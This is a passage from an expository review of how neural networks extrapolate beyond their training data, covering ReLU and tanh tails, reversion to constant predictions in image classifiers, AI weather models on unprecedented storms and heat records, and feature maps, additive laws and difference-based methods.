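| approaching 0 | approaching 0 | approaching 27 |

Making the pieces ten times narrower cuts the error inside the training interval by a factor of 100, but moves the prediction at x = 6 by less than 3. Even a perfect fit inside the interval leaves an error of 9 there. More layers can fit more pieces into the interval, but the outermost piece is still straight. Training on a wider interval would help only by moving the edge outward. A network trained from -6 to 6 would follow the line 12x - 36 instead of the parabola beyond x = 6.

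Training several networks and comparing them may not reveal the problem either. Rocha and colleagues trained a group of ReLU networks on 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and tested it at distances outside the training range. Their average error was 2.42, but their disagreement was only 9% of that, because the networks all continued in straight lines in much the same direction.

### Choosing an activation function that fits the target

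Since the tails come from the activation function, one remedy is to use one that resembles the target. Xu and colleagues tested tanh, cosine and quadratic (x²) activations. Under some conditions, each extrapolated well when the target was the same kind of function.

The tanh networks were trained on inputs between -100 and 100 and tested out to ±200. This is an easy test because tanh is within 0.01 of its final value beyond ±3, so almost all of the training range was already the plateau that the networks had to continue. Xu and colleagues note that the training range has to be wide enough for the networks to extrapolate. Cosine networks were hard to train with many input variables, so the test used only one or two and left out networks that had failed to fit the training data.

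The quadratic activation is the natural choice for the parabola. Two-layer networks trained on inputs between -1 and 1 and tested out to ±5 extrapolated quadratic targets well, but four-layer networks did not. A two-layer network squares once and can produce only polynomials of degree 2 or lower, while a four-layer network squares three times and can reach degree 8. Small unwanted terms of high degree cause little error inside the training range but large errors outside it, as with the polynomials fitted to Runge's function.

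A deeper squaring network can still represent the parabola exactly if it has biases. For example, (x²+1)² - (x²-1)² equals 4x², so a second squaring step can pass on x² multiplied by a constant. The four-layer networks may therefore struggle to find this solution among the many others that fit the data.

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) made such solutions easier to find by replacing half the ReLUs in each layer with units that either square their input or pass it on unchanged. A network can then carry x² through later layers without squaring it again, and can build x³ from two squaring steps, because (x²+x)² - (x²-x)² = 4x³. The mixed networks extrapolated polynomials of degree 2 and 3 much better than plain ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, so a network with several kinds of unit will tend to use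 those that suit the task. Their experiments are small, and the available units included the ones needed for polynomials.

### The absolute value and the sawtooth

A ReLU network can also extrapolate a function that isn't linear. The absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), so two units represent it exactly. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers |x| with almost no error far outside that interval. The training data include both arms and the corner between them, and the arms continue in straight lines.

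A sawtooth is made of straight pieces too, so a ReLU network can represent one with fifty teeth. If the training data contain only three teeth, however, the network has no examples of the other 47, and it continues the last edge it saw in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues use this contrast to separate two conditions for success:

- **Representability:** the hypothesis class must contain the true function.
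- **Observability:** the data must reveal which member of the class it is.

The parabola fails the first condition for a ReLU network, and the sawtooth fails the second. The absolute value meets both if the data include its corner. If the data run only from 1 to 3, |x| is identical to the line y = x over that range.

Even when both conditions hold in this sense, a network can fail to extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated |x| with some training settings and failed with others. The training method matters because other functions in the class match |x| from -3 to 3 but bend again further out. The linear extrapolation theorem limits these extra bends in very wide networks, but ordinary networks avoid them less reliably.

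### Does only an exact representation extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from these cases. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that produced the data. This means the model's parts and the ways they combine must match those of the mechanism, so that the two agree on every input by construction. A program that multiplies x by itself meets this criterion for the parabola, apart from rounding, but a network that fits the parabola with straight pieces does not, however small its error between -3 and 3.

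The criterion explains why the same ReLU network can succeed on |x| and fail on x², which a general shortage of data or computing power would not explain. It also explains why a model can be exact in only some respects. In the 1/r² experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained a second group of networks that received only the distance r, so rotating the input could not change the prediction. At angles missing from the training data, the error was about the same as before (0.046 compared with 0.049). At new distances, where the networks relied on a fitted curve, it rose to 4.88.

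They acknowledge that the criterion is not a theorem. They also limit their claim about diverging predictions to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, since many large models fall back to an average instead. For them, a counterexample would be a fitted approximation that exactly matches a mechanism not made of straight pieces, even on test inputs chosen to make it fail. This makes the criterion nearly true by definition, because a model that is exactly right on all inputs computes the same function as the mechanism, whatever its internal structure.

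People who use these models usually need an acceptable error at a particular distance from the training data. The line 6x - 9 is never equivalent to the parabola, but it stays within 1% of the parabola up to x = 3.33. Models that all fail the criterion can also differ greatly in accuracy. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid networks of different depths. Compared with a standard sigmoid network, the combination reduced the mean squared error outside the data from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but it did worse on tanh.

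The combined network is still made of sigmoids, so by their own theorem it must eventually level off while the sine wave continues. The criterion of Rocha and colleagues is therefore most convincing as a condition for being right at any distance from the data. An inexact model may be good enough over a limited distance, but the criterion doesn't provide a way to calculate that distance.

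## Image classifiers and weather models far from their data

The networks fitted to a parabola had a single input, and outside the training interval their errors grew without limit. Large networks with thousands of inputs often fail less severely. As the inputs become less like the training data, the predictions drift towards whatever was usual in that data.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this drift "reversion to the optimal constant solution". This is the best prediction a model could make without using its input, the constant with the lowest average loss over the training labels. For mean squared error, it is the average label. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises low probability for the correct class, and their optimal constant is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common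 classes, each class gets a probability of 10%. For networks that predict both a mean and a spread, it is the mean and spread of all the training labels.

Kang and colleagues tested these three losses on seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon product reviews. The image models were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, and the text model was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The test inputs differed from the training inputs in various ways. For example, networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches, and networks trained to estimate age from faces were tested on blurred faces.

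To score how far a test set was from the training data, Kang and colleagues trained a second, simple classifier to tell the two apart. The score is the average probability this classifier gives that examples from the test set belong to the test set. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set containing only one familiar kind of picture would also score highly, because it is easy to distinguish from the full mixture in the training data.

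With all three losses and both architectures, predictions generally came closer to the optimal constant solution as the score rose. Outputs shrinking towards zero can't explain this, because networks that predicted a spread predicted a larger one for unfamiliar inputs. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews to make the shift larger, and models tend to be less confident about those anyway.

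### How the signal fades

A layer with input φ, weight matrix W and biases b computes σ(Wφ + b). The matrix can respond strongly to some directions of φ and weakly to others. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and sets the second to zero turns (1, 0) into a vector of length 2, but turns (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length, into one of length 1.2. If five layers in a row each passed on only 60% of the usual signal, about 8% would be left.

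Kang and colleagues found this kind of fading in networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet. It happens in four steps:

1. During training, the weight matrices come to respond mainly to a few directions, and the signals from training inputs lie largely along them.
2. The signal from a rotated or noisy image lies less along those directions.
3. Its product with the weight matrix is therefore smaller, and the loss builds up from layer to layer.
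4. Near the output, little remains of the input, so the biases decide the prediction.

To check the last step, they set the signal at a late layer to zero and computed the output from the biases alone. This output was close to the optimal constant solution.

Their theory explains part of this. They show that training deep ReLU networks to separate two classes favours weight matrices that each respond to almost a single direction. If a signal has almost no component in that direction at even one layer, it nearly vanishes. They don't prove that unfamiliar inputs produce such signals. They also show that a bias in the last layer is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or -1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias matches the best constant prediction only if those examples contain the two classes in about the same proportions as the full training set.

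Some unfamiliar inputs produce a stronger signal. Adversarial inputs are the clearest case, because an attacker changes the pixels to increase the network's loss. When Kang and colleagues did this to handwritten digits, the signal grew at every layer and the predictions moved away from the constant. The age-estimating networks reverted to the constant on blurred faces. On faces with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, they predicted higher ages, perhaps because they had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

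Reverting to the best constant output makes a model cautious only if that output is itself cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, -4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one gives an average reward of 0.1·1 - 0.9·4 = -3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. These networks declined more often as the images became noisier. Ordinary classifiers almost never declined, since declining was never the correct label in their training data.

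### Classifiers that become more confident

According to Rocha and colleagues' summary, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf concluded in 2019 that ReLU classifiers make arbitrarily confident predictions far from the data. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the gap between the scores. Far out along a straight line, a ReLU classifier's scores change at a constant rate, so g can keep growing. If g equals 0.05 times the distance, the classifier is 73% confident at distance 20 and 99.3% confident at distance 100.

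Both results can hold because the strength of a signal depends on its size as well as its direction. As an input moves outward along a straight line, the ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off. From then on, the share of the signal that each matrix picks up settles at a fixed value, while the signal's size keeps growing with distance. Unless the class scores grow at the same rate, confidence approaches 100%.

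The kind of shift therefore matters most. Hein and colleagues' result concerns inputs that grow without limit, but a photograph's pixel values have a maximum. Sketches and blurred faces differ from the training images in content, while their pixel values stay in the usual range. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs up to a fixed size.

Whether the signal fades also depends on the number of input variables. An input with one variable can leave the data range only by becoming larger or smaller, but an input with thousands can keep a normal size and point in an unfamiliar direction, which is when the signal fades.

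Reversion does not require normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Kang and colleagues found similar fading with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither. For very large inputs, layer normalisation limits the output because it removes the size of the signal, but batch normalisation does not, because its scaling factors are fixed after training.

### A weather model trained without the strongest storms

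A sketch of a dog may be unlike anything in an image classifier's training data, but the correct output, "dog", is still a familiar label. Forecasting an unprecedented storm also requires an output beyond anything in the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weather model could do this by removing strong storms from its training data. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

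The weather model FourCastNet takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. For longer forecasts, it uses each prediction as its next input. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed the quarter of snapshots from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which took out roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they also used the full data and a version with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained five networks on each of the three versions and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which they treated as Category 5.

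The networks trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks trained without them failed in two ways, depending on when the forecast started:

- **Familiar input, unseen output:** Some forecasts started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa. They had some skill on the first day, but then the intensification slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa.
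- **Unseen input:** Other forecasts started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa. The networks forecast that it would weaken, back towards the strengths in their training data.

The distinction between unusual inputs and unusual outputs fades during a forecast, because an unusual output soon becomes an unusual input. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they became unstable and eventually diverged.

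This resembles the reversion of image classifiers, but the storms fell back towards the strongest cases in the training data, not towards average weather. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether signals faded inside the network. A simpler explanation is that the network may have learned that tropical storms stop strengthening at 988 hPa, which would fit its training data. They had removed each strong snapshot and the two before it, so the data contained no example of a tropical storm crossing that threshold.

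Standard scores did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The training data did include pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The two kinds of storm combine wind and pressure differently, and examples of one did not help the model predict the other. A value can therefore fall within the range of the training data but occur in conditions outside the training support.

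Training on strong storms of the same kind did help, even when they came from another ocean. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the networks still forecast intensification in that ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data set. This result wasn't guaranteed, because a network's inputs distinguish the oceans, so it could have learned separate rules for each.

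Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed the balance between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. Near the storm centre, even the forecasts from networks trained on all storms broke this balance, so poor physics alone doesn't explain why only the networks trained without strong storms failed. The experiment covers one fairly old model and one type of extreme, but its evidence is unusually clear because the researchers controlled what the training data contained.

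### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested already trained models on naturally occurring records. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. Counting each grid cell and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020.

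Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a high-resolution physics simulation run by the European weather centre ECMWF. Over all weather in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length, with the largest advantage in short forecasts. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data.

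Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even a perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern, falling further short on more extreme days. AI models that issue a single forecast often learn by minimising squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day's temperature is M + E degrees above normal, where M is predictable, E is not, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The best forecast of the average is M. On days that turn out to be y degrees above normal, this forecast averages r·y, where r is the share of the variance that is predictable. If r is 0.9, the forecast falls short by an average of 1 degree on days 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees on days 15 degrees above normal.

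Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, add that comparing an average with a single simulation such as HRES is unfair, because a single simulation isn't smoothed. The lack of smoothing doesn't fully explain the lead of HRES, because a simulation that returns M plus its own independent random part would also average r·y on the selected days, and so fall short by just as much. HRES fell short by much less, which suggests it had better information, a tendency towards extremes or an easier target.

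HRES may have had an easier target in the main comparison, because Zhang and colleagues checked it against ECMWF's own analysis, which was slightly less extreme than ERA5 on the heat and cold records found in ERA5. But HRES also did better when they checked it and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against that same analysis, and when they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record. The weakness is therefore probably real, at least in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, although the fact that it grows with the size of the record is poor evidence of a cap.

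A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and from ECMWF's physics ensemble both with and without a standard statistical correction. The first results column shows how much each system reduced the average squared error of the probabilities it gave for record heat three days ahead. The second shows how many records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, in forecasts up to five days ahead.

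| Ensemble | Error reduction relative to physics | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction removed most of the physics ensemble's misses, which means much of its problem was an easily fixed bias. Its corrected probabilities were still less accurate than those of the AI models.

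WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, but Wessel and colleagues counted records against 1979 to 2017, so its training data may have included equally extreme values at the same places for some of these events. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting records against 1979 to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles up to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every forecast length, including for values far beyond the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank for larger records and longer forecasts.

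Zhang and colleagues had expected ensemble models to have similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data. The newer results for heat and cold are evidence against that expectation. The size of the AI advantage is less certain, because Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that switching the reference data from ERA5 to ECMWF's analysis can reverse a ranking of models.

### Local and global records

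A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary in another, so good forecasts of local records don't show that a model can go beyond everything in its training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) distinguish extrapolation, where a model gets such a forecast right by learning from weaker events in the same place, from translocation, where it learns from equally strong or stronger events of the same kind elsewhere.

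One example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, the area around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the highest value in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi forecast the storm but predicted less than 33 mm of rain. Humidity and southerly wind were each within their local range, although their combination was new, so the most unusual part was the rainfall the models had to predict.

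Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north. Sun and colleagues examined which regions influenced the forecasts and retrained the models briefly on altered data. The results suggested translocation, with no evidence of extrapolation. Unlike in the cyclone study, they did not retrain the models from scratch without the similar storms, so this evidence is less direct.

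Newer models also struggle to predict peak winds in tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated the strongest winds. This may reflect the ERA5 training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, and the model's predicted winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's analysis, which has stronger winds.

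Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, addressed this by also training a model on measurements from nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In three-day forecasts, its error in maximum wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised regional physics model. The better training data removed much of the weakness by bringing strong winds into the training range. They did not test the model with the strongest storms withheld from training, so the results don't show whether it could forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its data.

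## A sine wave and its Taylor polynomial: data that fit two laws

The weather data without strong storms fit the real atmosphere, but they also fit a world in which tropical storms stop strengthening at 988 hPa. A sine wave and a polynomial show the same problem in a simpler form. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine is

T(x) = x - x³/6 + x⁵/120 - x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

The Taylor polynomial has the same value and first nine derivatives as sin x at x = 0. The two differ by at most 0.007 between -π and π, but they diverge quickly outside that range.

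| x | sin x | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000004 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | -1 | -0.44 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) call two laws observationally equivalent on a range of inputs if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most a small tolerance ε. For the sine and its Taylor polynomial, this difference is 0.0016 between -π and π.

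Every range has infinitely many such laws, and some of them agree exactly within it. For example, a function could equal sin x up to π and sin x + c(x-π)² beyond it. Its values between -π and π are the same for every c, so no amount of data from that range can determine c. Requiring the law to be smooth rules out some candidates, but sin x and T(x) are both infinitely smooth. Exact values on an interval would distinguish two analytic functions like these, but real measurements contain noise.

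### A limit on every test

Suppose we know the two candidate laws and have n measurements, each equal to the true law plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that uses these measurements to pick one of the two laws. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the laws, the test picks correctly with a probability of at most

Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the GELU formula.

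The bound comes from treating the n measurements as one point in n-dimensional space. Noise scatters this point around the centre predicted by the true law, and the two laws' centres are at most about √n·ε apart. If both laws are equally likely, the best rule is to pick the law whose centre is nearer. This rule fails only when noise pushes the point more than halfway towards the wrong centre, which gives the success rate above. A test's success rate on the harder of the two laws can't be higher than its average over both, so the bound also applies to the harder law.

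With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the bound is Φ(0.25), or about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A 95% success rate would take at least 4,300 measurements. For the sine and its polynomial with the same noise, the bound for 100 measurements is 52%, and a 95% success rate would take about 170,000 measurements.

The bound becomes useless once √n·ε is much larger than σ, because the data can then distinguish the two laws. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this is the case in their own experiments with simple functions. Those experiments show that standard models extrapolate poorly even when the data could in principle distinguish the two laws, so they don't demonstrate the impossibility result.

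### Cross-validation and points past the edge

Engineers often choose between models by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, fit each model on all parts but one, and score it on the part they left out. This guards well against overfitting, but every part comes from the same range of inputs. The scores are calculated from the same n measurements, so the bound applies to cross-validation as to any other test.

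Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four linear regressions fitted to 200 noisy measurements of a sine wave between -π and 0. The first regression used sin x and cos x as inputs, the second used the powers of x up to 7, the third used the powers up to 9, and the fourth used x alone. In 300 trials, cross-validation picked the sine and cosine 244 times (81%), the degree-7 polynomial 37 times, and the degree-9 polynomial 19 times.

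They then scored the same candidates on 100 extra points between 0 and π, just outside the training range. The sine and cosine scored best every time. The extra strip was as wide as the training range, so they also tried narrower strips. The next table gives the share of trials in which the candidate that scored best on the extra points also extrapolated best.

| Width of strip | Share of training range | With 10 points | With 100 points |
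|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1% | 60% | 72% |
| 0.16 | 5% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.64 | 20% | 99% | 99% |

A very thin strip did worse than cross-validation because the candidates barely differed there. Ten points in a strip one-fifth as wide as the training range were almost always enough.

A few points can be enough if they lie where sin x and T(x) differ by much more than the noise. With noise of 0.2, the best test has a 52% chance of telling the two apart from a hundred measurements between -π and π. At x = 5 they differ by 1.05, so the formula for the bound gives a chance of Φ(1.05/0.4), or 99.6%, from a single measurement.

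The comparison is a little unfair because cross-validation was done without the extra points. Points past the edge also only help us choose among the candidates on the list. They make the range of the data slightly wider, and infinitely many other laws agree on that wider range. Still, if a few more measurements are possible, it is usually better to take them outside the existing range.

### Feature maps as assumptions

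When data fit two laws equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a network learns. Aguilar and colleagues trained two copies of an MLP with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on 128 exact values of sin x between -π and π. One copy received x as input, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had an error of about 0.3% inside the training range.

They tested both from π to 3π and gave the same task to two foundation models, which are large models that others had already trained. TabPFN predicts entries in tables, and TimesFM continues time series. They kept the weights of both models frozen, so only the form of the input changed. Each error is the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so predicting zero everywhere would score 100%.

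| Model | Without the feature map | With sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The inputs x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine. The feature map therefore maps every test input to a part of the circle that the training inputs already cover, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle. This helps only because the true law has the same 2π period that is built into the feature map.

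TimesFM did well even without the feature map, probably because repeating series are common in the data used to train such models. Its bias toward waves is also an assumption. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of T(x) instead of sin x, it still predicted something close to a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% measured against sin x.

The opposite assumption is just as easy to build in. A method called SINDy searches for a short formula made of terms from a list. When the list included powers of x up to 9, SINDy recovered the polynomial exactly from the polynomial's data but produced errors of more than 9,999% when given the sine's data.

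The 0.3% error with (sin x, cos x) as inputs is unsurprising, because the target is one of the inputs. In a harder test, the target was sin(x)·cos(2x) and the inputs were the sines and cosines of x and 2x. The MLP had to learn how to combine these inputs, and its error outside the training range was 2.5%. Linear regression on the same inputs had an error of about 82%, because no weighted sum of them gives the target.

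A feature map that is slightly wrong can be hard to spot. In a test with two periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network waves whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error inside the training range was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 of a network with the correct frequency. Outside the range, its error rose to 0.258, while the other network's stayed at 0.008. The slightly wrong map still did better there than no feature map, which gave an error of 0.554.

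Another test showed that a partly correct assumption can increase the error. The target depended partly on the product of four periodic inputs. The network's error was 0.35 with no map, but between 0.50 and 0.60 when it was given the correct map for only one, two or three of those inputs.

Gradient descent did not reliably find the correct frequencies when the network had to learn them, either here or in the same authors' study of position encodings. With two inputs, the average error outside the training range was 0.509 for networks that had to learn their frequencies, 0.003 for networks given the correct frequencies, and 0.560 for networks with no map. The learned frequencies started from deliberately poor values, so a better starting point might help.

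A network with the right features still needs enough data. For a product of four sines, networks with the correct feature map and 81 training points did worse than always predicting the average. With 625 points, they explained 98.8% of the variation outside the training range.

### A power law, an exponential and the wrong model

The functions x² and 4ˣ⁻¹ both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4ˣ⁻¹ is 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 150 noisy measurements of one function or the other between 1 and 2, and tested them between 2 and 10.

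Logarithms turn either law into a straight line, but they are different logarithms. For the power law, log y = 2·log x, so log y is linear in log x. For the exponential, log y = (x-1)·log 4, so log y is linear in x. Someone who fits a straight line has to choose between them, and this choice decides the prediction. These are the errors when the data came from x²:

| Transformation | Model | Error from 2 to 10 |
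|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of x and y | Linear regression | 3.2% |
| Logarithms of x and y | TimesFM | 28.3% |
| Logarithms of x and y | MLP | 83.3% |
| Logarithms of x and y | TabPFN | 85.4% |
| Logarithm of y only | Linear regression | over 9,999% |
| None | MLP | 85.1% |

When the data came from the exponential, linear regression had an error of 12.8% using the logarithm of y only and 99.8% using the logarithms of both variables.

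The correct transformation barely helped the MLP. A logarithm, unlike the sine and cosine, leaves the test inputs outside the training range. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in the training data and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test data, so the model still has to extend a straight line, but a tanh network levels off. According to Aguilar and colleagues, TabPFN's predictions also stay within the range of the outputs in its data.

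Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the feature map, the transformation of the output and the type of model form a single assumption and have to fit together. The example supports this, but the tanh network failed partly because of its tail behaviour. A ReLU network has straight tails and could have continued the line much better, so the failure doesn't mean that neural networks in general can't use the transformation.

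They found the same pattern in real data on planets outside the solar system. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from its star, divided by the star's mass. In logarithms, this becomes

log(period) = 1.5·log(distance) - 0.5·log(mass) + constant.

The training data were 1,881 planets less than half the Earth-Sun distance from their star. The test data were 481 planets further out, at up to 20 times the Earth-Sun distance. An MLP on the plain distance and mass had an error of 6.9% on planets like the training ones and 79.0% on the distant ones. With logarithms, its error on the distant planets was still 60.9%. Linear regression on the logarithms recovered exponents of 1.493 and -0.493 and had an error of 3.8%, and SINDy had an error of 2.1%.

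Astronomers often use Kepler's law to calculate a planet's distance from its period and the star's mass, so many entries in the catalogue follow the law by construction. This makes the test weaker evidence from nature than it appears, but it does show that a network can fit such data well without following the underlying law outside the training range.

### Additive laws

Using sines or logarithms as features requires already knowing a lot about the law. Several theorems assume only a general kind of structure, with the details to be determined from the data.

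Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, start from the fact that not even two-layer networks have a guarantee outside the training support without further assumptions. They then consider additive laws, in which each input, or group of inputs, makes its own contribution:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

The functions f₁, f₂ and so on can have any shape. Dong and Ma prove that models of this form can extrapolate to new input distributions if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which means roughly that no feature is close to a weighted sum of the others.

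Suppose a field yields 2 tonnes of wheat with neither fertiliser nor irrigation, 3 tonnes with only fertiliser and 5 tonnes with only irrigation. If the effects are additive, fertiliser adds 1 tonne and irrigation adds 3, so the field would yield 6 tonnes with both. This combination is outside the training support, although the data include each treatment on its own.

The condition on the covariance matters because we can't separate the effects of inputs that always vary together. If farmers always use fertiliser and irrigation in equal amounts, we can learn only their combined effect from the data. Adding h(x₁) to the model and subtracting h(x₂), for any function h, would then leave its predictions on the training data unchanged.

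The method fails if the effects are not additive. For example, fertiliser may work better on wet soil, so that the true yield with both fertiliser and irrigation is 9 tonnes. This corresponds to an extra term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the farmer uses fertiliser or irrigation, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The term is zero in all three training cases, so it cannot be detected from the training data.

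In their work on engression, discussed below, Shen and Meinshausen point out two other limits of Dong and Ma's guarantee. It bounds the average error over a new distribution, not the error at each new point, and it assumes that the distribution of each input on its own doesn't shift much. An additive structure therefore helps with new combinations of familiar values, but not with a single input that leaves its range, as in the sine wave example.

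### Predicting from differences

In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) write an input x outside the training range as a training input x′, called the anchor, plus a difference Δ. If the training inputs run from 0 to 4, for example, the input 6 can be written as 3 + 3. The anchor 3 is in the training data, and the difference 3 also occurs there, such as between 1 and 4, so only their combination is new.

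The combination still needs a rule. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the law has the form

h(x′ + Δ) = f₁(Δ)·g₁(x′) + ... + fₚ(Δ)·gₚ(x′),

with a limited number p of products. Neural networks learn the functions f and g from pairs of training points.

With p = 1, we can work out a prediction by hand. Suppose the data contain the values 4 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 4. We arrange them by anchor and difference:

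| Anchor | Difference 1 | Difference 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | ? |

With a single product, each row is a multiple of the other. The second row is four times the first, so the missing value at x = 6 is 64, which is correct if the law is 2ˣ. But x² also gives 4 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 4, and it gives 36 at x = 6. x² needs three products (p = 3), because (x′+Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ².

Limiting the number of products is another way to choose between the sine and its polynomial. Since sin(x′+Δ) = sin x′·cos Δ + cos x′·sin Δ, the sine needs two products, while the degree-9 polynomial needs ten. A model with p = 2 can therefore represent the sine but not the polynomial. A model with p = 10 can represent both, so the limit doesn't rule out either.

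Netanyahu and colleagues prove that the test error is at most

κ²·(1 + 64M⁴/s⁴)

times the training error, provided that the training error is small enough. The number κ measures how well the training pairs cover the required anchors and differences, with larger values for worse coverage. M is the largest size of the true outputs, and s is small if the training pairs hardly use some of the p products. The factor can be very large, so the theorem mainly shows that a nearly perfect fit carries over to the new combinations when the assumptions hold.

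If the law needs more products than the model has, the prediction can be wrong even when the model fits the training data, as with x² in the example. The training range also limits how far the method can predict. Training inputs from 0 to 4 differ by at most 4, so no anchor can extend predictions to inputs above 8. The difference between two inputs must also be meaningful, as it clearly is for positions and temperatures but not clearly for raw photographs.

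### Noise that reaches past the edge

Noise is normally a nuisance, but it can carry information about what lies outside the data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compare two ways for noise η to enter a law g:

- **Noise after the law:** Y = g(X) + η, as when an instrument misreads the result.
- **Noise before the law:** Y = g(X + η), as when the actual input differs a little from the recorded one.

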